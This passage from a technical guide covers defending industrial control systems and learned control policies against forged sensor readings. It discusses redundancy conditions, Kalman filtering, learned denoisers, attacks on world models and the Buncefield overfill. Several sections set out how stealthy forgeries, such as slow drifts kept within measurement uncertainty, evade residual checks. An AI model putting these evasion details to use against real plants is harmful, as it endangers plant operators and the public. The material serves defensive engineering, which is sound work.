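where *z* is the difference between two possible states and supp lists the sensors on which that difference shows. Any two states must therefore look different on more than 2*s* sensors within *T* readings. Chong, Wakaiki and Hespanha, in *Observability of linear systems under adversarial attacks*, proved the same condition for plants described in continuous time.

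An example with four gauges on one tank, two of them forged, shows why the number is 2*s* rather than *s*. If two gauges read 0 and two read −0.4 metres, either pair could be the false one. More generally, suppose two states, *a* and *b*, differ on only 2*s* sensors. The plant is in state *a*, and the attacker makes half of those sensors report what they would read in state *b*. The other half still fit *a*, and all the remaining sensors fit both. Each state now fits the readings if *s* sensors are false, so no calculation can choose between them. Al-Eryani (2026) points out in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that the attacker never has to imitate state *b* completely, because the unaltered half, which the attacker doesn't control, also looks as if it could be forged.

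The condition is also sufficient. If each of two explanations of the readings rules out at most *s* sensors, then together they rule out at most 2*s*. The remaining sensors' readings are consistent with both explanations, so if those sensors determine the state, it must be the same in both.

A plant can tolerate false readings from fewer than half of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems reach this maximum, but many quantities in a real plant don't affect each other, so it may tolerate fewer. For example, if two unconnected tanks have three gauges each, the six sensors could at best tolerate two false ones, but two forged gauges on the same tank outvote the third, so the plant tolerates only one. If a pipe joins the tanks, the level in one affects the other, and any two gauges are in principle enough to determine both levels, but noise can make the calculation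 useless. If the pipe evens out 1 percent of the difference in level between one reading and the next, 5 millimetres of noise in one tank's gauge becomes an error of 0.7 metres in the other tank's level when it is calculated from two successive readings.

A high ratio of sensors to unknowns therefore doesn't guarantee that false readings will be detected. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, simulated a small power grid with 72 measurements for 27 state variables. An attacker who changed the measurements to match a different but possible state left the residual unchanged.

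The theorem's limit covers the worst case, so recovery is sometimes possible beyond it. The methods in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) can recover the state under certain conditions even when more than half of the sensors are false. If three of five gauges give forged readings but all three show different levels, the two correct gauges can still be identified because they agree. An engineer cannot count on an attacker to forge readings that disagree.

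### Detecting a false sensor and correcting for it

Detection needs less redundancy than correction. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) notes that a plant has no undetectable attacks on *k* sensors if it stays observable after the removal of any *k*. Two gauges on a tank are enough to show that one is false, but not which. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, describe what the engineer knows in each case, given at most *s* false sensors and no noise:

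| Plant stays observable after removing | States that fit the readings | Example with one forged gauge |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than *s* sensors | possibly infinitely many | one gauge |
| any *s* sensors | a finite number | two gauges |
| any 2*s* sensors | only the true one | three gauges |

The middle row is still useful because a controller can choose a command that is safe for every state on the list. If the example tank's two gauges read 0 and −0.4 metres, the inflow must not exceed the outflow, since the tank may already be full. Tan and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated unstable plant with 11 sensors, five of them false. Some of the plant's behaviour showed on only nine sensors, but it would have had to show on all 11 to guarantee that the true state could be identified. The unprotected controller left the safe region, while the one restricted to such commands stayed inside.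 However, an attacker can stop the tank from filling by forging a high level reading.

A safety system may not need the whole state. In Al-Eryani's simulated mobile phone network with six cells, a monitor checked for overload and handed control to a simple backup. The monitor could tolerate one false channel if it had to estimate the load on every cell, two if only one cell mattered for safety, and three if only the total load did.

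### The cost of computing the answer

Chong and colleagues' method assumes that at most *s* sensors are false. It computes an estimate from every group of sensors that leaves out *s* of them, compares each estimate with those from smaller groups that leave out another *s*, and keeps the estimate with the least disagreement. This takes little computation for three gauges, but 20 sensors with five false require 15,504 groups and about 47 million comparisons.

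*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no method that is fast for every plant. Even checking the 2*s* condition is hard in the same sense. A linear plant's behaviour, though, is a sum of modes, patterns that grow or fade at their own rates. The paper also shows that in the common case where at least 2*s* + 1 sensors can detect each mode, a majority vote on each mode recovers the state quickly.

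For other cases, Fawzi and colleagues minimize the total size of the disagreements between the readings and the estimated state, which a computer can do efficiently, instead of looking for the fewest false sensors that explain the readings. When several gauges read one level at one moment, this method gives the median. It works only if, for any two different states, any *s* sensors account for less than half of the total change in the readings between them. *SMT-Based Observer Design for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, by Shoukry, Chong and colleagues, instead uses a logic solver to search for the false sensors.

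Computing time seldom matters for a single tank or loop. With ten sensors, one of them false, the engineer has to test the removal of each of the 45 possible pairs, which takes a computer well under a second.

### When several sensors count as one

The theorem is stated in terms of the number of false sensors, but an attacker rarely compromises them one at a time. A single break-in may compromise three gauges of the same model on the same network. *A systems and control perspective of CPS security* (Dibaji, Pirani and colleagues, 2019) reports that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, recorded readings during stable operation and replayed them to other monitoring sites. Adding more screens would not have helped, because they would have shown the same replayed values.

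Shared causes of failure also weaken protection against ordinary faults. If each of three float switches independently fails to trip 1 percent of the time, at least two fail together 0.03 percent of the time. If a tenth of each switch's failures affect all three at once, that figure rises to 0.12 percent.

The engineer should therefore apply the 2*s* condition to causes instead of sensors. To correct for any one cause, the plant must stay observable after the removal of every sensor that any two causes can reach. Suppose a tank has these gauges:

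| Gauge | Measuring principle | Maker | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | radar | X | 1 |
| B | floor pressure | X | 2 |
| C | float | Y | 1 |

Suppose gauges A and B come from maker X, and gauges A and C are on network 1. No single maker or network reaches all three, so a forged level always leaves at least one gauge in disagreement. But the disagreement doesn't show which reading is right. If A and C agree and B differs, an attacker on network 1 may have forged A and C, or an attacker using a flaw in maker X's software may have forged B. Moving C to a third network wouldn't be enough, because the flaw in maker X's software would still affect both A and B. Correcting for any one compromised maker or network takes three gauges, no two of which share a maker or a network.

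Combining sensors that work on different principles protects against false readings that originate at the tank. Foam can distort a radar gauge's reading but hardly changes the pressure at the floor, while a change in the liquid's density shifts the pressure reading but hardly affects the radar. Using different kinds of sensors also helps against an attacker who feeds a sensor false physical signals without touching the network. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment in which fake signals to a vehicle's onboard encoder triggered its anti-lock brakes.

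Power supplies and clocks are easier to overlook. A failing supply can disturb every gauge it feeds. If two gauges take their time from a server that is 60 seconds wrong while the water rises 1 millimetre per second, both levels are 60 millimetres wrong for their time stamps. The two gauges then outvote a correct third gauge.

Encrypting and signing readings makes them harder to alter in transit but, as Al-Eryani notes, doesn't make them true. If someone has tampered with a gauge's calibration, its false readings will still carry valid signatures.

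The strongest addition is a sensor whose readings the attacker cannot alter. Fawzi and colleagues describe a plant in which a local controller receives true readings by wire, while the supervisory system depends on vulnerable wireless links. A tank can have a float switch wired directly to a relay that closes the inlet valve, whatever the policy commands. If the protected readings alone determine the state, the monitor can recover it even when all the others are false. In Al-Eryani's network, three protected counters were enough for this, and the number of false channels the monitor could tolerate rose from two to six.

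### Buncefield

A 2005 accident at the Buncefield oil depot in England shows how two separate level sensors can both fail to protect a tank. The official findings are in *Buncefield*, by the Competent Authority (Britain's Health and Safety Executive and Environment Agency, acting together).

On the evening of 10 December, Tank 912 began filling with petrol from a pipeline. At 3:05 a.m. its gauge stuck, and the control room display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The tank had three high-level alarms, but all three used the stuck gauge, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves, but it also failed. Petrol began to spill at 5:37. By the time the vapour exploded, shortly after 6 a.m., more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

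The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The installers apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering, so they left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in, or fall into, a position that disabled the switch after a periodic test.

The gauge and the switch worked on separate signals, but the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge. The gauge stuck 14 times in just over three months, and neither the contractor nor the site responded effectively. Staff often cleared the fault by raising the gauge to the top and letting it settle. The switch was also disabled, and the Competent Authority found that the problems with each device increased the dependence on the other.

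Comparing the gauge with a level calculated from the pipeline's flow could have revealed the fault. The flow was 550 cubic metres per hour before a late increase to 900. At the lower rate, ten minutes of filling adds 92 cubic metres, or 1.5 percent of the tank's capacity, so a display that stayed constant would soon have contradicted the flow. The overflow was still two and a half hours away. But the supervisors had no independent reading of this pipeline's flow, and tanks could fill and empty at the same time. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level didn't match the filling data.

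According to Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield*, the investigation board called for independent, automatic overfill protection and for fail-safe sensors in place of simple switches. Both are more important with a learned controller, because it acts on a stuck reading at every step and may keep opening the valve to correct it, whereas the stuck gauge at Buncefield misled people who were only watching the tank.

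### Where to put one more sensor

If the budget allows only one addition, the coverage table and the policy's gradients can help choose it by showing which undetected false reading can do the most harm. For overflow of the example tank, the most harmful is a slow forgery of the level reading. The table compares three additions at about three standard deviations, assuming that the new level sensor is well calibrated and has 5 millimetres of noise.

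| Added sensor | Forgery of the level that can go undetected |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 metres per hour, for as long as the attack lasts |
| Second outflow meter | 0.26 metres per hour, for as long as the attack lasts |
| Second level gauge on the same network | any amount, if the attacker controls that network |
| Floor pressure sensor, wired separately | 21 millimetres in total |

The extra flow meter delays an undetected overflow by only about nine minutes, while the pressure sensor almost eliminates the slow attack. If a chlorine overdose would be worse than an overflow, a second chlorine sensor may be worth buying instead, because no relation in the coverage table checks chlorine.

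With two level sensors, the engineer can sometimes use the mass balance to identify a false reading. If the attacker lowers one reading by 5 millimetres every 10 seconds, the two readings are 60 millimetres apart after two minutes. That is nearly eight times the balance's uncertainty, so the engineer can tell from the flows which sensor is wrong. If the attacker lowers the reading by 0.1 metres per hour instead, the gap takes 13 minutes to reach 21 millimetres, and by then the balance's uncertainty is about as large. The engineer then knows that one sensor is wrong but needs a manual measurement to find out which.

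In a larger plant, intuition about where to put sensors can fail. Al-Eryani placed two protected counters in a ring of six cells. The monitor tolerated two false channels when the counters were next to each other, but only one when they were as far apart as possible. Another layout could reverse this result, so the engineer should calculate the 2*s* condition for each candidate position instead of just spreading the sensors out.

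### Maintenance and disagreement alarms

More gauges mean more repairs. If each gauge fails once every five years, a tank with three needs a repair every 20 months on average. During the repair the tank has only two gauges, which can reveal a false reading but not correct it. The display should show operators when only two gauges are working, and the plant should not run that way for weeks.

Rarely used switches need regular tests because their failures otherwise go unnoticed. A switch that fails once in 20 years and is tested every year is out of order about 2.5 percent of the time. Buncefield showed that the test procedure has to end with proof that the switch is working again. Failures are easier to notice in a gauge that reports continuously, because its readings usually start to disagree with those of the other gauges.

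Those disagreements add to the operators' alarms. Three gauges form three pairs, and a limit of three standard deviations on each pair raises about 70 false alarms a day at one reading every 10 seconds. Averaging the difference over seven minutes reduces its noise from 7 millimetres to about 1. Calibration errors then determine how tight the limit can be. A tight limit is harder to set for different kinds of sensors, because they respond differently to foam, temperature and density. The engineer can correct for a known effect, for instance by measuring the density. Widening the limit instead lets an attacker shift the median further, because a forged reading can move it by as much as the other two gauges disagree.

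## Feeding the policy a filtered estimate instead of raw readings

When no second sensor can confirm a reading, an engineer can put a filter between the sensor and the policy. The filter uses a model to predict the plant's state, adjusts the prediction slightly towards the new reading, and passes the resulting state estimate to the policy. This reduces the effect of a brief false reading, but a persistent one gradually pulls the estimate towards it.

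### The Kalman filter

The standard choice is the Kalman filter, which *K-Score* (2026) traces to a 1960 paper by Kalman. It is designed for linear plants with Gaussian noise, as *GRATE* (2025) notes. Suppose a single quantity *x* changes as $x_k = a x_{k-1} + c u_{k-1} + w_{k-1}$, where *u* is a known input such as a metered flow and *w* is a random disturbance with variance *Q*. The sensor's noise has variance *R*. At each step the filter predicts, compares and corrects:

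$$\text{predict:}\quad \hat x_k^- = a\hat x_{k-1} + c\,u_{k-1}, \qquad P_k^- = a^2 P_{k-1} + Q$$

$$\text{compare:}\quad r_k = y_k - \hat x_k^-$$

$$\text{correct:}\quad G_k = \frac{P_k^-}{P_k^- + R}, \qquad \hat x_k = \hat x_k^- + G_k r_k, \qquad P_k = (1-G_k)P_k^-$$

*P* is the filter's estimate of its own error variance. The gain *G*, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the new reading. A precise sensor moves the gain towards 1, so the estimate follows the readings, and a precise model moves it towards 0. To estimate several quantities, the filter follows the same steps with vectors and matrices.

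In the example tank, *a* is 1 because the water level stays constant unless water flows in or out. If disturbances move the level by about 1.1 millimetres per reading, the gain settles at 0.2. The estimate is then typically off by 2.2 millimetres, compared with 5 for a raw reading.

Nonlinear plants need a modified filter. The extended Kalman filter replaces the model with a straight-line approximation around the current estimate. The unscented Kalman filter runs a few chosen states near the estimate through the full model and calculates the new mean and spread from the results. The cubature filter is similar but chooses those states differently.

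*Cubature Kalman Filter as a Robust State Estimator Against Model Uncertainty* (2025) compares the extended and cubature filters on a simulated power system under four attacks, including frozen and delayed readings. The cubature filter followed the true state closely in all four, but the extended filter did not. However, the false-data attack cut the filter's gain to 5 percent or less of its proper value, so the filter almost ignored the false readings and its good tracking under that attack mainly reflects an accurate model.

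### What a false offset does to the estimate

Suppose an attacker adds a constant offset *b* to every reading. The known input affects the plant and the prediction equally, so it cancels out, and the error *e* that the attack causes in the estimate follows

$$e_k = (1-G)\,a\,e_{k-1} + G\,b$$

If a state is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, such as a vessel's temperature above its surroundings as it cools, and the filter gain is 0.2, the first false reading moves the estimate by 0.2*b*. After that, the estimate's error follows $e_k = 0.72\,e_{k-1} + 0.2\,b$ and settles at 0.2*b*/0.28, or about 0.71*b*. The residual settles at 0.36*b* because the model predicts at each step that the false excess will decay, but it persists in the readings.

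A tank's level doesn't decay, so the equation becomes $e_k = 0.8\,e_{k-1} + 0.2\,b$. The estimate ends up wrong by the full $b$, and the residual returns to zero.

| False readings so far | Decaying state: error | Decaying state: residual | Tank: error | Tank: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20*b* | 1.00*b* | 0.20*b* | 1.00*b* |
| 5 | 0.58*b* | 0.53*b* | 0.67*b* | 0.41*b* |
| 20 | 0.71*b* | 0.36*b* | 0.99*b* | 0.01*b* |

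If the attacker stops after one false reading, the error shrinks by 20 to 28 percent per step and soon vanishes. Filtering therefore weakens brief spikes but lets slow offsets through. A smaller gain reduces the error for the decaying state. With a gain of 0.05, the estimate's error settles at 0.34*b* and the residual at 0.69*b*. In the tank, a smaller gain only delays the full error.

Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, derive the residual for any linear plant and any gain. They then look for the gain that best reveals the least detectable offset an attacker could use to do a given amount of harm. The Kalman gain is best at the moment the attack begins, but they compute other gains for later moments. The gain with the smallest error in normal operation may therefore not be the best for detecting a lasting offset.

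A filter alone gives little protection against the original attack on the example tank, which subtracts 0.4 metres from every reading. The first false reading lowers the estimate by 8 centimetres and the second by another 6, which is enough to make the policy open the valve fully. The tank overflows about two seconds later than it would without the filter.

A very large spike can do more harm with the filter than without it. When the policy acts on raw readings, a single false reading of −0.4 metres opens the valve fully for 10 seconds and raises the water by 1 centimetre. The filter spreads that error over the next minute, keeping the valve partly open, and the water rises by about 2 centimetres. The raw spike does less harm because the valve can't open past its maximum, so most of the spike's size has no effect.

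The filter does make a gradual forgery easier to detect. When each prediction started from the last reading, an attacker who lowered the level by 5 millimetres per reading left a residual of 5 millimetres. With the filter, the estimate lags behind the forgery, so the residual grows to 5/0.2 = 25 millimetres, or 4.5 times its normal standard deviation of 5.6. Even a test on single residuals is likely to catch that within about a minute. A forgery that grows by 1 millimetre per reading leaves a residual of 5 millimetres, which is still within the noise.

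### Giving a suspect sensor less weight, or none

The filter described so far gives every reading the same weight, however implausible. One remedy is to limit the residual before the correction step, for example to three standard deviations, or 17 millimetres in the tank. No single reading can then move the estimate by more than 3.4 millimetres. The other is to reject the gauge and calculate the level from the flow meters alone. The table shows the results of both against the original attack.

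| What the policy acts on | Time until the tank overflows | How long the residual stays above three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | 5 minutes | 1 reading |
| Filter, gain 0.2 | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Filter with limited residuals | 16 minutes | until the overflow |
| Filter that rejects the gauge | about 3 hours | until the overflow |

The last row is for flow meters that err by a typical amount in the harmful direction. Limiting the residual more than triples the time available and keeps the alarm from clearing while the reading is false. Both remedies take little work to add to an existing filter.

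Rejecting the gauge is dangerous when the model is wrong and the gauge is right. Suppose an unmetered pipe starts adding 0.005 cubic metres per second to the tank. The true level rises 5 millimetres more per reading than the model predicts, which leaves a residual as large as the gradual forgery's. A filter with a rejection threshold of three standard deviations rejects the gauge within about a minute. Its estimate then stays at the normal level while the tank overflows in about ten minutes. Rejection is safer when another sensor can confirm that the gauge is wrong.

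*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) bases the decision to drop a sensor on a running probability that the sensor is under attack. A graph records which sensors contribute to which parts of the estimate, so an alarm about one part raises the attack probability only for the sensors that contribute to it. The calculation also accounts for the tendency of alarms to repeat. Suppose a sensor has a 1 percent chance of being under attack. After a step with no alarm, the chance of an alarm is 50 percent during an attack and 1 percent otherwise, so the first alarm raises the attack probability to 34 percent. After a step with an alarm, the chance of another is 90 percent during an attack and 50 percent otherwise, so a second alarm in a row raises the probability only to 48 percent. Treating the two alarms as independent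 would have given 96 percent, and the filter might have dropped a healthy sensor.

A disabled sensor's earlier false readings still affect the estimate, so Andersson and Dán store recent readings and can rerun an extended Kalman filter over them without that sensor. This works only if the stored history goes back to before the attack. In tests on a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart, with a wheel encoder, a camera and a motion sensor, their method clearly outperformed filters that only give outlying readings less weight, especially in long attacks. This fits the arithmetic above, because even a sensor with a small weight pulls the estimate towards its false value given enough time.

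### Training the policy on estimates

An engineer can add a filter to a finished policy or train the policy with the filter in place. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) reports a test of the first approach on a controller for a simulated fluid flow. A fixed linear filter gave each new reading a weight of one tenth, and the controller used the filtered estimates without retraining. The accumulated cost was 74.92, compared with 71.93 for a comparison policy trained with a standard algorithm. The confidence interval for the difference was within the 10 percent margin that the researchers had set beforehand.

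Training on raw noisy readings also works while the noise is modest. In *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026), a policy for steering an electric vehicle kept its accuracy at noise levels up to the 0.02 used in training, on the study's scale, and got sharply worse only beyond 0.05. In *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025), a policy learned to calm a simulated chaotic system from 64 sensors with 5 percent noise. At 10 percent, learning failed because the noise corrupted the values from which the algorithm estimates future reward. This failure is a good reason to filter readings during training as well as afterwards.

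These results concern noise, which averages out. Training with the filter in place also helps protect against false readings, because the simulator can add offsets and drifts as well, and the policy learns what the filter's errors look like. The policy should then receive only the estimate. If it also receives the raw reading and training includes no attacks, it may learn to rely on whichever is more useful at the moment, which would let an attacker influence the command directly again.

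When a policy learns on real equipment, errors in the state estimate can corrupt its reward as well as its input. Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, trained a two-legged robot to dribble a football into a goal, using an unscented Kalman filter on the robot's own sensors. The filter could be wrong about the ball whenever the robot couldn't see it, so they added a learned model that corrects its internal state only when the ball is in view. In a plant, a false level reading could reward the policy for overfilling a tank, so the reward should come from a separate gauge.

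### Delay and uncertainty

A filter that predicts the level from the flows adds no delay when the policy opens a valve, because the prediction already includes the extra water. It lags only behind changes missing from the model. With a gain of 0.2, the estimate takes about ten readings, or 100 seconds, to cover 90 percent of an unexpected jump, and it stays 20 millimetres behind during a steady unexpected rise of 5 millimetres per reading. Smoothing without a model lags behind expected changes too. With the same gain, it trails by 40 millimetres when the valve is fully open and the level rises 10 millimetres per reading. These lags matter little in a slow tank, but in a fast loop such as pressure control, a policy trained without the delay may overcorrect and oscillate.

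Giving the policy the variance *P* as well may not make it act cautiously when the estimate is poor, because in an ordinary Kalman filter *P* depends on *a*, *Q* and *R* and not on the readings. Under the original attack, *P* still implies a typical error of 2.2 millimetres when the estimate is wrong by 400. *P* does grow when a sensor drops out or the filter rejects it, but it may grow too slowly. After an hour without the level gauge, *P* for the tank would imply an error of 21 millimetres. The true error is typically about 100, because the flow meters err in the same direction at every step, while *P* is calculated as if the disturbances were independent.

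A measure based on recent residuals is therefore more useful to the policy than *P* alone. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Adaptive Control for Intelligent Manufacturing Systems*, Kong and Zhou give their policy both an unscented Kalman filter's estimate and the output of an anomaly detector that uses the residuals. The detector perfectly classified the anomalies in a manufacturing dataset of 10,000 time steps, but this is a weak test of security because recorded anomalies don't change in response to the detector. A false reading that leaves no residual would look normal to both the filter and the detector.

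### Learned filters

A Kalman filter needs a model of the plant. A neural network can instead learn from recordings what normal sequences of readings look like and use that to correct false ones.

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this approach for learned policies. One network learns to compress and reproduce normal sequences of observations. If its reproduction of the latest observation differs too much from the original, a second network replaces the observation with a repaired one. Xiong and colleagues trained the second network on recorded observations to which they had added attacks, without attacking a running robot or changing the policy.

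The tests covered five simulated robots with two policies each. On one humanoid policy, an attack learned by trial and error cut the reward to 585, and the defence raised it to 5,130. Without an attack, defended policies kept at least 91 percent of their reward. Protection was uneven, though. One policy for a four-legged robot earned 5,538 without an attack but only 1,042 under its worst attack, even with the defence.

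Xiong and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew both networks and tried to fool them and the policy at the same time. The largest further loss of reward was 28 percent. In 23 of 40 tests, the informed attack did less damage than the uninformed one. An informed attacker can always use the uninformed attack, so in those tests the search for a better attack failed. A stronger search could cause losses above 28 percent.

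Later defences use diffusion models, networks that generate realistic data by removing noise in many small steps. DMBP uses one to reconstruct the true state from recent observations. DP-DQN estimates the possible true states behind an observation and combines this estimate with a policy trained to be pessimistic. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on both, made with full knowledge of the policy and the defence. The attack uses its own diffusion model to create realistic but false images. In one variant, each false image continues the false history that the policy has already seen.

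In the video game Freeway, an undisturbed policy scores 34.1. DP-DQN scored at least 28.5 against older attacks that changed every pixel by a limited amount. Against the false history, DP-DQN scored only 10.6 and DMBP scored 19.2. In a driving simulator, the same attack reduced the score from 40.3 to 4.8 with DP-DQN and 6.2 with DMBP. Both defences failed because they compared each new observation with earlier ones that were also false, which is also why the tank's residual returned to zero. Sun and colleagues note that a single true observation could expose the invented history. In a tank, a separately wired float switch provides such an observation.

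The neural network can also learn from simulated attacks whose details are known. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) trained a drone controller in two stages. First, a "teacher" network received the drone's readings along with the identity of the attacked sensor and the size and duration of the error. It condensed these into 20 numbers and their uncertainties, from which the policy learned to fly. Then a "student" network learned to produce the same numbers from the last 200 time steps of sensor data alone. Only the student and the policy run on the drone.

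On a simulated quadcopter, Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with a policy from adversarial training. "Success" means finishing within 5 metres of the goal.

| Attack | ARMOR: success | ARMOR: crashes | Adversarial training: success | Adversarial training: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds seen in training, average | 87% | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Slowly growing GPS error | 81% | 0% | 63% | 18% |
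| Gyroscope, after training on GPS attacks only | 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| GPS, after training on gyroscope attacks only | 70% | 5% | 5% | 70% |

The advantage is small for familiar attacks and large for unfamiliar ones, which matter more because a plant's owner can't list every attack in advance. But all these attacks followed preset patterns, such as a drift or an oscillation. Dash and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the student network and chose false readings to mislead it, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against one. A drone also has several sensors that respond to the same motion, whereas in a tank with one level gauge, a network can't learn to recognize a forgery that stays within the flow meters' error, because the readings don't contain enough information to reveal it.

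Other learned filters train against an adversary or learn to fit the plant's equations. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks* trains a network to correct a pendulum's readings while an adversary learns to falsify them. The network can use the fact that the squares of an angle's sine and cosine must sum to one. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a state estimator for power grids that is trained without attacks. It learns to fit both the grid's equations and the data, and adjusts the balance between them during training. This should help against false readings that violate the equations, but not against a coordinated set that matches a different possible state.

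### Misleading a world model

A world model is a network that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change after each action. An encoder turns the observation, often a camera image, into a compact internal state, and a predictor estimates the next state. In the widely used Dreamer family of agents, the network then corrects this prediction with the new observation, much as a Kalman filter does. Unlike the tank's filter, the network has no fixed correction gain that an engineer can inspect.

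Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, attacked four such agents on 20 simulated robot and control tasks, with full access to the networks. On one set of tasks, the most robust agent scored 82 percent of the maximum under random image noise, averaged over several noise levels. Under optimized changes of the same sizes, it scored 35 to 42 percent. The two most damaging kinds of attack affected the action indirectly, one by lowering the agent's forecast of future reward and the other by making its choice of action less certain.

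Attacks in the first half of a run did more damage than attacks in the second half. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute this to false information persisting in the internal state. That is plausible, but an early attack also leaves the robot in a bad position for longer, which would lower the score even if the agent's memory recovered at once. Agents recovered well when true images were frequent. With one image in four falsified, the most robust agent scored close to what it did under random noise.

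They also tried compression, median filtering and added noise as simple image filters. Compression and median filtering recovered part of the lost performance, but they helped less once the attacker accounted for the filter.

Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) attacked four world models in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*. They altered an image slightly until the encoder produced nearly the same internal state as it did for a chosen false scene. In three tasks, a world model then ranked a plan suited to the false scene above the right one in 63 to 90 percent of cases.

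Rathbun and colleagues proved that a better predictor cannot make up for an encoder that gives two different situations the same internal state, because the predictor has to forecast the same future for both. In their experiments, training the predictor on attacked data helped little or not at all, and made it worse on normal images. Training the encoder to give attacked and clean images the same internal state worked much better, cutting the share of wrong rankings to between 7 and 15 percent. The attacker had access to the networks' weights, which makes this stronger evidence than a test with preset attacks.

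A physical check has to compare readings before an encoder compresses them, because two levels that the encoder has merged will look identical to any later check.

Encoder training helps only against image changes that leave the true scene recognizable, and Rathbun and colleagues limited their attacker to such changes. A false tank level would be correct for another state of the tank, so the encoder has nothing to filter out. One of their four models resisted the targeted attacks better than the others in planning tasks, probably because it also received the true state directly from the simulator. In a plant, the nearest equivalent is a reading that reaches the filter by a path the attacker cannot alter.

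## Deciding what the controller does after an alarm

The policy's next command is due within seconds of an alarm, so the engineer has to decide in advance what should happen to that command. Responses range in severity from recording the alarm and carrying on to stopping the plant. Each relies on something an attacker may also have compromised, and most can do damage if the alarm is false.

| Response | What must still be trustworthy | How it can make matters worse |
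|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm and continue | The readings the policy uses | A real attack continues until someone reads the log |
| Ignore the suspect sensor | The choice of suspect and the other sensors | The software may discard the only true reading |
| Run briefly on the model's prediction | The model, its inputs and its starting value | The error grows and no reading corrects it |
| Limit the command | The actuator and any reading that sets the limit | The limit may block a command the plant needs |
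| Hand over to a simple backup controller | The backup's code, sensors and actuators | The backup may act on the same false reading |
| Hand over to a person | The display, and a trained person with enough time | The person may be too slow, or the display may mislead them |
| Shut down | The valves, and the safety of the stopped plant | Supply stops, and restarting carries its own risks |

A more severe response isn't always safer. Closing the example tank's inlet prevents an overflow, but at the normal outflow the water level then falls by a metre about every eight minutes. In a data centre, stopping the cooling would cause the overheating that operators want to avoid.

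Ignoring a sensor is risky because a failed physics check may not show which reading is false. If an attacker forges the tank's outflow reading, a rule that always discards the level reading will discard a correct value. A neural network also needs a number for every input. If the software replaces the missing level with zero, the policy acts as if the tank were at its normal maximum. The engineer should supply an estimate instead, or train the policy with sensors missing at random.

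Limiting the command is often a good early response because it requires less knowledge of the plant's state. Suppose the software caps the tank's inflow at the metered outflow. The level then typically rises by no more than about 0.1 metres per hour because of flow-meter error, whether the tank is full or 0.4 metres low. That leaves about three hours for someone to check the tank. The cap fails if the attacker also forges the flow readings, and it stops a tank that really is low from refilling.

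### The time budget

A response works only if it takes effect before the plant becomes unsafe:

$$T_{detect} + T_{switch} + T_{plant} < T_{unsafe}$$

The terms on the left are the delay before the alarm, the time needed to change the command, and the time the plant takes to respond. $T_{unsafe}$ is the time from the start of the attack until the plant becomes unsafe if nobody intervenes.

If the example tank's outlet is shut while the inlet supplies its normal 0.02 cubic metres per second, the level rises 0.12 metres a minute and covers the 0.3 metres to the overflow in 2.5 minutes. If the policy opens the inlet to its maximum of 0.03 cubic metres per second, the tank overflows in 100 seconds.

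To keep the inlet at its normal flow, the attacker must hide a rise of 20 millimetres at every reading, which CUSUM with a threshold of 35 millimetres detects within about three readings. To open the inlet fully, the attacker must make the level appear at least 0.1 metres lower, and the limit on single residuals detects that jump at once. The table is based on assumed times of 10 seconds for switching and 30 seconds for closing the valve.

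| | Inlet at normal flow | Inlet fully open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 s | 10 s |
| Switching | 10 s | 10 s |
| Valve closing | 30 s | 30 s |
| Total | 70 s | 50 s |
| Time to overflow | 150 s | 100 s |

An automatic response is fast enough in both cases, but a person may respond too slowly. In the fire at BP's Toledo refinery, seven minutes passed between a high-level alarm and the operator's radio call.

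An attacker can also use up the margin beforehand. A forged drift of just under 0.3 metres per hour stays within the mass balance's uncertainty and could raise the water by 0.25 metres in about 50 minutes. If the outlet then shuts, the remaining 5 centimetres fill in 25 seconds, well before the valve closes. The engineer should therefore calculate $T_{unsafe}$ from the highest water level the checks could miss. With a separately wired pressure sensor, the undetected error is at most about 21 millimetres, which shortens the margin by only 10 seconds.

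### How long a prediction stays usable

If the software stops using the level gauge, it can calculate the level from the last trusted reading and the flows. The table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) for three sources of flow data. It assumes the starting level has 5 millimetres of noise, the valve curve is accurate to 3 percent, and a guess at the outflow is typically 10 percent wrong. The last column gives the time until three standard deviations of error reach 0.1 metres.

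| Source of the flows | After 1 minute | After 10 minutes | After 1 hour | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flow meters | 5 mm | 18 mm | 102 mm | 19 minutes |
| Valve curve and outflow meter | 6 mm | 38 mm | 228 mm | 9 minutes |
| Valve curve and guessed outflow | 13 mm | 125 mm | 752 mm | 2.6 minutes |

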